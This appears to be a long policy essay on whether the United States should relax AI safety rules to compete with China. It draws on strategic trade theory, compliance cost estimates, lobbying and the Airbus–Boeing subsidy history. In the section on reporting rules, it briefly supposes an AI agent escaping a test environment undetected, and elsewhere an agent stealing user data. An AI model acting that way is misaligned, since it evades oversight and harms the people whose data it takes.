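The two governments' stated aims are unclear. Trump's wish to "stay number one by a lot" suggests he would rather win than have both sides hold back. Amodei would slow down, but only as far as the American lead allows. Xin Qiang of Fudan University, one of several Chinese critics of American policy quoted in the state-run Global Times, objected to this kind of thinking and argued that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in existing advantages (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting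 global governance*). Equal restraint now would leave the United States ahead, so China may see less to gain from it than the United States does.

The two governments have at least begun to exchange information. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Before Xi's return visit in September, negotiators proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust as one of the main obstacles.

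On 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed the agreement from the Chinese side and said the next round of the dialogue would take place in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The channel could keep an accident from turning into a crisis, but it doesn't show either government whether the other is enforcing its safety rules, which is the information a stag hunt requires.

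When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks, as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke. The most specific result was an understanding that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. Bessent told CNBC that this had "nothing to do with competition", AsiaOne reported. The two sides may have been able to agree on it because neither had to give up any of its lead.

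## What a government would have to know

Even if no foreign government retaliated, a government would need a lot of information to help its champion profitably. In the Brander-Spencer model, the best subsidy is (a − 2c + c*)/4, so officials have to know how much buyers will pay (a), what a unit costs the home firm (c) and what it costs the foreign firm (c*). They also need to know how many firms there are, whether the firms compete on quantity or price, and what the foreign government will do. Foreign governments seldom help their firms through a single payment. They may combine cheap loans, state purchases, arranged mergers and shared research, and the officials providing this help may not know its total value.

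A small mistake about the home firm's costs does little harm. When both firms have a unit cost of 40, the best subsidy is 15 and the country gains 50. If the government wrongly believed the home firm's cost was 30, it would pay a subsidy of 20 and the country would still gain about 44. The gain would disappear only if the subsidy reached 30, twice the right amount. Misjudging how the firms compete is much worse, since a subsidy of 15 lost the country 76 in the matching example of price competition. Yet economists know least about how firms compete. Krugman (1987) wrote in *Is Free Trade Passé?* that economists have no reliable models of how firms in an oligopoly behave, and that the rules of the contest are often obscure even to the firms.

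### A small subsidy that wins a market

Krugman's article contains the best-known version of the Boeing and Airbus example, in which the world market has room for only one new aircraft. His payoffs, also invented, are these:

| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | Each loses 5 | Boeing earns 100 |
| Boeing stays out | Airbus earns 100 | Neither earns anything |

Boeing has a head start, so without a subsidy it builds and Airbus stays out. If Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 10 before Boeing commits, Airbus builds, Boeing stays out, and Europe is 100 better off after paying the subsidy.

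Later textbooks change one assumption by letting Boeing build the aircraft more cheaply. In Macmillan's *High-Technology Export Subsidies*, Boeing then earns 5 when both firms build and 125 when it builds alone. A European subsidy of 10 still brings Airbus into the market, but Boeing no longer leaves. Airbus ends up with 5, including the subsidy, so Europe loses 5 overall. A cost advantage worth only 10 to Boeing when both firms build turns Europe's gain of 100 into a loss. In *Controversies in Trade Policy*, a set of slides for Krugman's textbook, Bishop (2009) gives a version in which Europe pays a subsidy of 25 and loses 20. He adds that Boeing might be the only one that knows its technology is better.

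This objection to subsidies is weaker than it looks. If Europe thinks there is an even chance that Boeing has the advantage, the subsidy of 10 has an expected gain of 47.5. Europe should pay unless it is more than 95% sure that Boeing will stay, or more than 83% sure if failure would cost Europe 20. A badly informed government could reasonably take that bet. But it needs to know whether the possible gain is in fact 20 times the possible loss, and its main source on that is likely to be the company asking for the money.

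Relaxing a safety rule can expose a government to much larger losses than a subsidy would. A government that promises a subsidy of 10 can lose at most 10, plus the cost of raising the money. If it instead drops a safety rule that would have cost Airbus 10, then at even odds it comes out ahead on average as long as the expected harm is below 57.5. The actual harm could be far larger, though, because no budget caps it.

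### What firms would rather not say

The best subsidy rises as the home firm's cost falls. If the government asks the firm for its costs, the firm therefore has reason to understate them, a point Brander credits to Kar-yiu Wong. In the example, a firm with a cost of 40 that convinces the government its cost is 30 gets 20 per unit instead of 15. Its profit rises by 211 and taxpayers pay 217 more. The country as a whole loses only about 6, so the lie mainly moves money from taxpayers to shareholders. Gene Grossman made the general complaint in a 1986 critique of export promotion that a government that wants to target its help has to rely on firms with an interest in misleading it.

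Larry Qiu studied a government that doesn't know the home firm's cost and offers it a menu of subsidies to choose from. Suppose the cost is either 30 or 40, and both the home firm and its foreign rival know which, but the government doesn't. The government offers 15 per unit for free, or 20 per unit for a fee of 230. Getting 20 instead of 15 is worth about 256 to a low-cost firm and 211 to a high-cost one, so only the low-cost firm pays the fee, and its choice reveals its cost. In Qiu's model, where the foreign firm doesn't know the cost either, such a menu gives the government the same result as full information, provided firms compete on quantity.

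Brainard and Martimort (1992), in *Strategic Trade Policy With Incompletely Informed Policymakers*, were less optimistic. They assumed that the foreign firm knows the home firm's cost and only the home government doesn't. The government's ignorance then weakens its commitment and lowers the best subsidy. If it is ignorant enough, it should tax the firm instead. This literature is rather fragile, because Giovanni Maggi later proved that a related model Brainard and Martimort published in 1996 has no equilibrium.

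A firm that deals with its government for many years may choose to share information with it. In Creane and Miyagiwa's (2007) model, in *Information and disclosure in strategic trade policy*, firms and governments can agree in advance that the firm will share whatever it learns about demand or costs. Firms share everything when they compete on quantity, because the government then raises the subsidy when the market is good and extra help is worth most, but they share nothing when they compete on price. Creane and Miyagiwa cite the US Export-Import Bank, which, in return for supporting a large aircraft deal, requires at least three years of the airline's operating statistics, such as how full its planes fly, and financial projections for the next five years.

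A government can learn about a company by offering it a subsidy, because the applicant has to disclose its accounts. Exempting a company from a safety rule also helps it, but tends to leave the government with less information than before, particularly when the rule consists of testing and reporting.

When a company wants relief from a rule rather than a subsidy, it has reason to exaggerate its burden instead of its strength. In the earlier example, dropping a safety rule that costs 6 per unit benefits the country only if the rule prevents less than 7.33 of harm. Suppose the firm says the rule costs 9. If the government believes this, it will put the break-even point at about 10.6 and drop a rule that prevents 10 of harm, leaving the country 64 worse off. Overstating the cost by half raises the break-even point by more than twice as much as foreign rivalry properly does.

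### How large are the gains?

Economists have tried to fill in the missing numbers by calibration. They put official statistics into a model of an industry and choose the unknown numbers so that the model reproduces actual trade. They can then change a tariff or subsidy and compute the result. Venables (1994), in *Trade Policy under Imperfect Competition*, did this for nine European industries, from pharmaceuticals to footwear, building on earlier work with Alasdair Smith. He used data for 1982, modelled the United Kingdom acting alone, and repeated each calculation under four assumptions about how firms compete.

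The gains from tariffs were small. With a fixed number of firms, they exceeded 2.5% of British spending on the product in only one industry, artificial fibres. They passed 5% there, mainly because buyers hardly cut their purchases when the price rose. The average gain across all industries and forms of competition was largest, at 0.99%, with a 15% tariff.

Export subsidies, which are closer to the Brander-Spencer model, produced smaller gains. A 4% subsidy yielded as much as 1% of consumption in only one case, again artificial fibres. It helped under every form of competition in only three of the nine industries.

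The losses could be much larger than the gains. When Venables let firms enter and leave the market in his model, a 4% export subsidy for office machinery cost Britain up to 19% of consumption. The subsidy drove the industry out of some other countries and British exports soared, so Britain would have won by the standard of the competition argument, but taxpayers had to subsidise every extra sale. A 2% subsidy for the same industry lost 4.4% if firms competed on quantity but gained 0.9% if they competed on price, which is the reverse of what the simpler models predict.

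Studies of the American car market had similar results. In one by Avinash Dixit, described by Brander, the best combination of tariff and subsidy for 1979 would have gained the United States $309 million, about 1% of the total benefit the country drew from the industry. Krishna, Hogan and Swagel then used the same cost data with a different assumption about demand and concluded that the United States should have *subsidised* Japanese imports. A calibration of the memory-chip market also found only modest effects on American welfare.

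Brander still warned against overstating the case against intervention. He called the information requirements "high, but not impossibly high", since a well-meaning government could observe or reasonably estimate most of what it needs to know. He also cited Dani Rodrik's comparison of four countries that had targeted particular industries, with mixed results. Krugman agreed that uncertainty alone is a reason for caution and hard study, not for doing nothing. He favored free trade as a rule of thumb because he thought the gains from intervention were small as well as uncertain, and were outweighed by the risk of lobbying by firms.

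A study of 1982 can't rule out that the gains from AI are larger than those from footwear or office machinery. But Venables and Brander both stress that the policies in the calibrations moved a great deal of production and trade while hardly changing national income. Evidence that a lighter rule would win American laboratories many customers is therefore not enough to show that it would make the United States much richer.

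### What AI rules cost in money and time

To decide whether to relax an AI safety rule, a government needs to know how much the rule costs developers, how long it delays them and how much harm it prevents. The most detailed official cost estimates come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. It put the cost of compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system complied. Together, these costs come to between 5% and 9% of the system's price. A company with no quality management system would also have to set one up, which a supporting study estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

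The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the same supporting study to argue that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers who worked on the study replied that its highest figure, an overhead of 17%, applied only to companies that didn't already meet any of the requirements. Most of the disagreement was about how much companies would have done without the law, which outsiders can't easily observe.

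Those estimates concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to simplify its digital laws, including those on data, cybersecurity and AI, and expected the whole package to save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Even that saving, for all European businesses over several years, is little more than a tenth of OpenAI's computing budget of roughly $50 billion for 2026.

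For frontier developers, public figures are scarce, and much of the evidence is what the companies say:

- Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025 on the ground that it would make formal what Anthropic and other leading developers were already doing.
- OpenAI asked California's governor in August 2025 to treat companies that followed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as complying with state requirements too. This suggests that it worried at least partly about doing the same work twice.
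- Google signed the EU code but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe.
- Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the law and would hold back frontier models in Europe.

None of these statements gives a figure for the cost of compliance. Anthropic's suggests that SB 53 costs it very little, while Meta's implies that the EU code is a heavy burden. The companies face much the same technical task, so the difference probably reflects their policies and interests as well as their costs.

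At a deliberately high guess, a large laboratory would need 100 full-time people, at $1 million each, to comply with the frontier rules. That $100 million would be 0.2% of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, and about 2.4% of what Anthropic spent on computing for research in 2025. For a developer just above California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, it would be a fifth of revenue. Such a company would presumably need far fewer people, but fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue.

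Delaying a model's release probably costs a company more than the compliance paperwork does. OpenAI's recent revenue was about $10 billion a quarter, so if a new model would raise revenue by 10%, each month of delay would lose the company about $330 million in sales. That is more than three times the assumed yearly cost of compliance staff. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act sets a waiting period, so the delay depends on how long the testing takes and whether the company would have done it anyway.

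The evidence on delays is a little better. OpenAI said in 2023 that it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that some testers had less than a week with a new model. People familiar with the work blamed competition. A rule that restored the earlier practice could delay each model by several months, while one that only required a published report on the tests might cause almost no delay. This difference matters more than all the paperwork, but it is easy to miss when people discuss "regulation" in general.

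Companies also release products late in places with stricter rules. Meta's AI assistant reached the European Union in March 2025, about a year and a half after its American launch. Meta had paused the European release after Ireland's data protection regulator raised objections under privacy law rather than a safety rule. Nothing suggests that the delay slowed Meta's research in California.

### Evidence from older rules

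Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes that rules slow innovation much. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance, and that environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. What companies report is weak evidence, for the reasons already given, and both carmakers also benefited from public support. But Abiri draws on serious research on environmental rules.

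Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can lead firms to innovations that pay for part of the cost of compliance, or even more than all of it. This is known as the Porter hypothesis. In one of their examples, Dutch flower growers under pressure to stop polluting soil and groundwater moved to greenhouses where the plants grew in water and rock wool, which reduced disease and saved fertiliser. Critics asked why firms would need a law to make them do something profitable. Porter and van der Linde answered that managers have limited time and information, and overlook opportunities until something makes them look.

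Economists usually separate a weak form of the hypothesis, that rules cause some innovation, from a strong one, that the innovation leaves firms more competitive than before. The evidence favours the weak form. In a 2017 review, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found that countries that adopt strict environmental policies before others can suffer small short-run losses in trade, jobs and productivity, mostly in energy-intensive or heavily polluting industries. Transport costs, closeness to customers and the quality of local workers affected where firms invested more than the rules did. The rules did encourage cleaner technology, but the benefits did not cover the regulated firms' costs. Abiri correctly cites this review for its finding of small effects, but it does not support the stronger claim that rules usually help the firms that follow them.

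Regulators have tended to overestimate what their rules will cost. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared the predicted and actual costs of 28 rules, most of them American. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. But the forecasts were often too high because the rules reduced less pollution than expected, so the benefits may have been smaller too.

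The environmental studies mostly measure what rules cost factories that make established products. Few measure the loss from releasing a product three months late, which is the main worry in AI, where models soon go out of date. They also cover rules that let production continue, so they provide little evidence about a rule that would stop a laboratory from training its next model. But the effects on competitiveness were small even for steel mills and cement works, which may spend a noticeable share of their revenue on pollution control. If a leading laboratory spends a fraction of 1% of its budget on testing and reports, the effect of that spending should be smaller still.

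Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022) found a much larger effect from digital regulation than any in the environmental review. After the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. But the GDPR applied to nearly everyone who handled personal data, including people who wrote apps in their spare time, whereas SB 53 puts its main duties on large companies. The study is therefore a good reason to keep such thresholds, but it offers little support for exempting the largest laboratories.

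### Reporting rules as a source of information

A government can put rough bounds on compliance costs, but the harm that a rule prevents is much harder to estimate. In 1987, Krugman asked whether a dollar of semiconductor research brought ten cents or ten dollars of benefit to other firms, and answered, "Nobody really knows." He explained that knowledge passes between firms without leaving a paper trail. Harm from AI is often hard to trace too. If an agent gets out of a test environment and does no visible damage, the developer may be the only one who can find out, and it may lose customers or be sued if it publishes the fact.

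Reporting rules give a government records to learn from. SB 53 requires incident reports and published frameworks, and large developers must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using models internally. From 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on incidents, with company names removed. Over several years, these records should show how often incidents happen and whether the measures developers describe make a difference. The frameworks may also give officials a better idea of what compliance takes, because they describe the tests companies say they run.

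Such information can be very valuable even to someone who wants fewer rules. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the safety rule costing 6 per unit prevents only 2 of harm per unit, and a 10% chance that it prevents 100. The average is 11.8, so a government that can't tell which is true should keep the rule, and the country gets 400. If reports revealed the truth, the government could drop the rule when it prevents only 2 and keep it when it prevents 100, and the country would get about 515 on average. Reporting would be worth paying for as long as it cost less than 115, and in this example most of the benefit comes from deregulation.

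Supporters of the competition argument should therefore want to keep reporting rules even if they want to relax others. Reporting rules are also among the cheapest to comply with, and because their costs are mostly fixed, they shift little or no profit to foreign firms. If the government repealed them first because they look like red tape, it would have to judge every other rule by what the companies chose to tell it.

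A developer's reports can leave things out, describe tests vaguely or miss an incident, which is why some proposals add outside auditors. Even without the threat of fines, AI companies would have reason to be guarded, because they seem to compete largely on price, and in Creane and Miyagiwa's model firms that compete on price share nothing voluntarily. The public may also see little of what officials learn. The federal government, for example, now reviews frontier systems on confidential terms. Incident counts can't include a catastrophe that has never happened. Reports of near misses and of dangerous abilities found in testing can narrow the range of reasonable estimates for such a disaster, but a government deciding on the strictest rules, those that hold a model back, still won't know the harm to within a factor of ten.

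## Lobbying and capture

A company has reason to spend money lobbying for a policy that would raise its profits. In the Cournot example, the best subsidy raises the home firm's profit by 500 but national income by only 50. The firm would pay up to 500 to get the subsidy. Once its lobbying has used up more than 50 worth of lawyers, consultants and advertising, the country is worse off than it would have been with neither the subsidy nor the lobbying.

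The gap is wider when the lobbying is for a weaker safety rule. Dropping the rule that costs the home firm 6 per unit and prevents harm of 7 raises the firm's profit by 176 and national income by 8. If the people who would suffer the harm also organise, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, a standard assumption that goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, the firm spends about 44 and its opponents about 42. Together they spend 86 on a decision worth 8 to the country. Some of that money may only change hands, which costs the country nothing, but the lobbyists could have spent their working hours on something useful.

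Brander wrote in 1995 that most contributors to strategic trade theory would see any government's attempt to apply it as "something of a Pandora's box". He expected such attempts to widen the scope for "socially wasteful transfer-seeking". He suggested that free trade might be a country's best option once lobbying is taken into account, even where a different policy is optimal in the models.

### Protection for sale

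The best-known model of how lobbies shape trade policy comes from Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*. Some industries have a lobby and others don't. The lobbies offer the government contributions in return for favourable policies, and the government cares about both contributions and the general welfare. In the simplest version world prices are fixed, so there are no foreign rents to win, and a government that ignored contributions would choose free trade. The model gives a tariff for each industry:

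t/(1 + t) = [(I − α)/(β/(1 − β) + α)] × (z/e)

Here t is the tariff rate, I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the share of the population that lobbies represent. The government gives welfare a weight of β and contributions a weight of 1 − β. z is home output divided by imports, and e measures how strongly imports respond to price.

An industry with a lobby gets protection, and gets more of it when home output is large compared with imports, because its owners then gain more from a higher price. An industry without a lobby gets a negative tariff, which in effect subsidises its foreign competitors. If every industry had a lobby and every citizen belonged to one, their demands would cancel out and the result would be free trade. The people an unsafe AI system might harm, however, can hardly form a lobby, because most of them don't know they will be harmed until it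 happens.

Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in a paper also titled *Protection for Sale*, tested the formula against American non-tariff trade barriers in 1983. The pattern across industries broadly fitted the model, but the government seemed to care much less about contributions than they had expected. They estimated weights of about 0.98 on welfare and 0.02 on contributions.

Suppose a government with these weights is deciding whether to keep the safety rule, and the home firm is the only organised group. The firm would contribute up to 176 to remove the rule. Its lobbying raises the harm per unit above which the government keeps the rule from 7.33 to only 7.48. Even if the government gave contributions and welfare equal weight, the threshold would be 14.67.

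The estimate uses 1983 manufacturing data, so it may not hold for AI. But it suggests that contributions buy little from a government that knows the facts, as the government in this model does. When the company in the earlier example overstated its compliance costs by half, the threshold rose to about 10.6, a shift roughly twenty times as large as the one from contributions here. Misleading a government may therefore be far more effective than paying it, and a company that persuades officials that a rule will give China the lead may not need to contribute anything.

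### Help without a budget line

A subsidy appears in a budget, so a legislature has to vote for it, auditors can add it up, and opponents can ask what the country got for the money. In the example, paying the home firm's compliance costs takes 144 from taxpayers, while dropping the rule instead does harm of 168 that no public account records. Someone whose data an AI agent has stolen may never learn which system did it, let alone that the developer had skipped a test that would have caught the problem.

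Economists have had trouble explaining why governments use indirect tools to help companies. Rodrik (1994) complained in *What Does the Political Economy Literature on Trade Policy (Not) Tell Us* that existing models treated trade policy as a way to redistribute income without explaining why governments prefer it to more direct methods. Coate and Morris (1995) offered an answer. If voters can't tell whether a policy serves the public or a special interest, a politician who wants to reward the special interest may avoid an obvious cash payment and choose a more wasteful policy with a plausible public purpose. Staying ahead of China is a plausible public purpose, and few voters can judge whether a particular testing rule affects it.

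Subsidies are also easier to end. Congress has to renew the charter of the US Export-Import Bank every few years, and in 2015 it let the charter lapse for five months. Congress then revived the bank, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee that a subsidy will end, but this one did force the bank's supporters to win another vote.

A regulator that loses its staff and powers is hard to restore. In 1995 Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on science and technology, and later attempts to revive the office failed. A government can set an end date for deregulation, as the June draft bill did by limiting its pre-emption of state AI laws to three years. But a state that let its AI specialists go in the first year would have to hire replacements in the fourth, competing with AI laboratories that pay far more.

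### China in lobbying campaigns

Technology companies used China as an argument against other kinds of regulation before there were AI safety laws to oppose. *US-China AI Race* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, collects examples. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 a trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that several antitrust bills threatened national security. Twelve former senior defence officials signed a similar letter, and Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies. Meanwhile, China was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own champions, including Alibaba and Tencent.

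In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. According to Transformer, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering how people used them, so it is hard to tell whether the warning about China influenced his decision. A year later he signed another AI safety bill, SB 53.

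The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race in 2025. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan that year, and cited the race in asking for lighter rules, faster construction of data centres and more government use of AI. According to Transformer, Altman was already warning American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and saying that OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to compete. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match people at most intellectual work.) One official concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

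Companies also use the race with China to argue for opposite policies. Nvidia, which sells chips, has said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world" and called export controls misguided. Anthropic, which buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, has called for tighter controls. Each position suits the company's business. They can't both be right about what keeps America ahead, and officials can't tell which is right by how much each company worries about China.

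Some of the officials come from the industry. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI. A government that wants to understand AI has good reason to hire people who have worked on it. But people from the same few firms are likely to share beliefs about regulation, and they don't need to be bribed to act on them.

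### The 2026 midterms

The industry has also spent heavily on elections through super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the campaign that ended in November 2026. That total includes groups on both sides of the regulation debate.

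The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants a single federal rulebook that overrides state laws, and says it will oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". The founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the network's finances, reports that it has raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on election races. The network had already announced more than $140 million in April, as Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported, but that figure included affiliated groups, one of which is a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

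The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York State's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that the industry became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most they spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters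 rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

However, winning seats is only part of what such groups want. Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a network of super PACs set up by the cryptocurrency industry. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, describes how the crypto groups back likely winners, which rewards friends and produces a high success rate. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White thinks much of these groups' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the defeats have reduced that fear.

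The industry can easily afford to try again. On the rough figures in the previous section, delaying a new model by a month would cost OpenAI about $330 million in sales, nearly nine times what Leading the Future spent on all its races. A donor could rationally spend as much as Leading the Future did for a fairly small chance of preventing one such delay.

### Companies that ask for rules

Some money from the AI industry goes to groups that support stricter rules. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on the condition that none of it goes to elections. But a company may also gain from a stricter rule if the rule hurts its competitors more than it hurts the company.

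Suppose an established firm faces a newcomer in the Cournot market, where two equal firms earn 400 each. The newcomer must first spend 350 to develop its product, so it enters and makes 50. Then a new rule requires each firm to buy an audit for 60. The newcomer would lose 10, so it stays out, and the established firm makes 840 after paying for its own audit. The established firm would lobby for this rule even if the audit prevented no harm. Buyers would lose 350, because the price would rise from 60 to 70 and they would buy less.

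In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that many of Anthropic's customers are start-ups and that the company had supported SB 53, which spares smaller developers. The reply is fairly strong on SB 53, because the law's main duties apply only above a revenue threshold and so can't keep newcomers out the way the audit does. The charge would be stronger against a rule requiring every developer to get a licence.

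Karpf thinks that Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Anthropic wants the government to require testing and auditing that the company already does, which would cost it little and its less careful competitors more. But a careful company with no wish to exclude anyone would ask for the same rule, since otherwise its competitors could undercut it by skipping the tests. We therefore can't infer Anthropic's motive from its support for the rule.

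Karpf's other worry is that such rules would be too weak. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories, as bank supervisors do in some banks. Karpf points out that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them. He argues that evaluators who worked at Anthropic for a fifth of its employees' pay would eventually apply for jobs there, and that if the industry paid them properly, they would depend on the companies they were checking. He compares this to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. Sacks and Karpf both accuse Anthropic of shaping regulation for its own benefit, but Sacks wants fewer rules, while Karpf wants a government that enforces them.

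Capture can also work across borders. *AI Regulation: Competition, Arbitrage & Regulatory Capture* (Filippo Lancieri, Laura Edelson and Stefan Bechtold, 2025) examines how governments use AI, privacy and copyright law to promote their national interests, while companies try to influence the rules and play governments off against each other. Regulatory arbitrage means moving business to wherever the rules are lightest, or threatening to. In May 2023, for instance, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, though he withdrew the threat within days.

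Governments can limit arbitrage by agreeing on common rules, but a company that manages to write those rules also gains more than it would from writing one country's. If each country makes its own rules, a company has to persuade each government separately and comply with many different laws. Lancieri and colleagues expect mostly fragmented regulation, with some agreement among countries that have similar interests, and they warn of a race to the bottom, as Abiri notes. The American fight over pre-emption raises the same problem domestically. A single federal law would save companies from complying with fifty different state laws, and it would also leave them only one legislature to persuade.

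### How much an interested party's word is worth

Abiri argues that the case for deregulation persists because it serves powerful interests. That may explain why people repeat the argument so often, but it doesn't make the argument false, since a company would profit from making it whether or not it was true.

A financial interest does not prove that someone is insincere. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that the survival of the free world depended on staying ahead of China in AI, and shortly afterwards started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Someone who honestly expected AI to decide the balance of power might well make the same investments.

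A company's interest in a rule makes its warnings about that rule less informative. Suppose an official thinks there is an even chance that a rule would make American laboratories lose their lead. If a laboratory would object 95% of the time when the rule would have that effect and 90% when it wouldn't, its objection should raise the official's estimate from 50% to only about 51%. A warning from someone with nothing to gain should count for more, and so should records that outsiders can check, such as how long the required tests took.

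The amount of lobbying doesn't help an official choose which rules to relax either. Whether the country gains from dropping a rule depends on how much harm the rule prevents. But the firm in the example gains 176 whether that harm is 7 per unit or 700, so it will lobby just as hard in both cases. If a government accepts the competition argument for relaxing one rule, perhaps correctly, it should expect firms to make the same argument against all the others.

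Officials could learn more about why a company opposes a rule by offering to pay its compliance costs instead of dropping the rule. In the example, the firm earns 576 either way, so if cost is its only concern, it should be willing to accept the money. If it still wants the rule gone, it must be worried about something else. That could be a real competitive problem, such as the months that testing takes, or what the test results would reveal to a court.

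## Aircraft: subsidies to Airbus and Boeing, and the certification of the 737 MAX

Governments have given the makers of large passenger jets both public money and lighter oversight, so the industry provides evidence on both kinds of help. It is also the closest real-world match to the Brander-Spencer model. Boeing and Airbus build nearly all the large jets that airlines buy, many of their customers are in third countries, and the cost of developing a new aircraft keeps most other firms out. Boeing spent almost eight years and more than $15 billion developing the 787, according to the American technology policy think tank ITIF (2018).

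### Launch aid for Airbus, contracts for Boeing

In 1967 the French, British and German governments agreed to pay the whole cost of developing a European wide-body jet, which became the A300 (Works in Progress, *How Airbus took off*). They expected to spend $532 million, about $4.7 billion in today's money (American Compass, *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing*). No private investor was ready to finance a direct competitor to Boeing.

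Their main tool became known as launch aid. A government lends Airbus part of the cost of developing a particular aircraft, and Airbus repays the loan through a charge on each one it sells, so it repays little if the aircraft sells badly. Baldwin and Krugman (1988) point out in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* that such a loan is debt in name but closely resembles a shareholding. The German government also gave the German partner in Airbus exchange-rate guarantees, which mattered because airlines pay for jets in dollars. Klepper examines these guarantees in a study of the industry.

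Instead of launch aid, Boeing received military orders, research contracts from NASA and the Pentagon, and tax breaks from Washington State, where it builds most of its jets. Its first jet airliner, the 707, shared much of its early development with a tanker for the US Air Force. European governments have long argued that this support has the same effect as their loans to Airbus.

The size of the Airbus subsidy is hard to estimate because the cost of a loan to taxpayers depends on how well the aircraft sells. Britain recovered the £250 million it lent for the A320 and went on collecting royalties. The A320 has since become the most delivered jet airliner in history. The A380 sold much worse, and Airbus stopped making it in 2021 after 251 deliveries. Germany had lent €942 million for the A380, and about €600 million was still outstanding when Airbus announced the end of production in 2019.

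### Who gained from Airbus

Baldwin and Krugman simulated the competition between the A300 and Boeing's 767, after first working out in theory who should gain. When the A300 appeared in 1974, no other aircraft was much like it. It was smaller than the American wide-bodies and cheaper to run than the narrow-bodies, so airlines everywhere benefited. Everyone gained except possibly Europe, whose taxpayers were covering the losses.

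That changed when Boeing began delivering the 767 in 1982. Without Airbus, Boeing would have had this part of the market almost to itself. The United States sold more of these jets abroad than it bought, so Boeing's lost profit outweighed what American airlines saved. Airlines in other countries still gained from lower prices.

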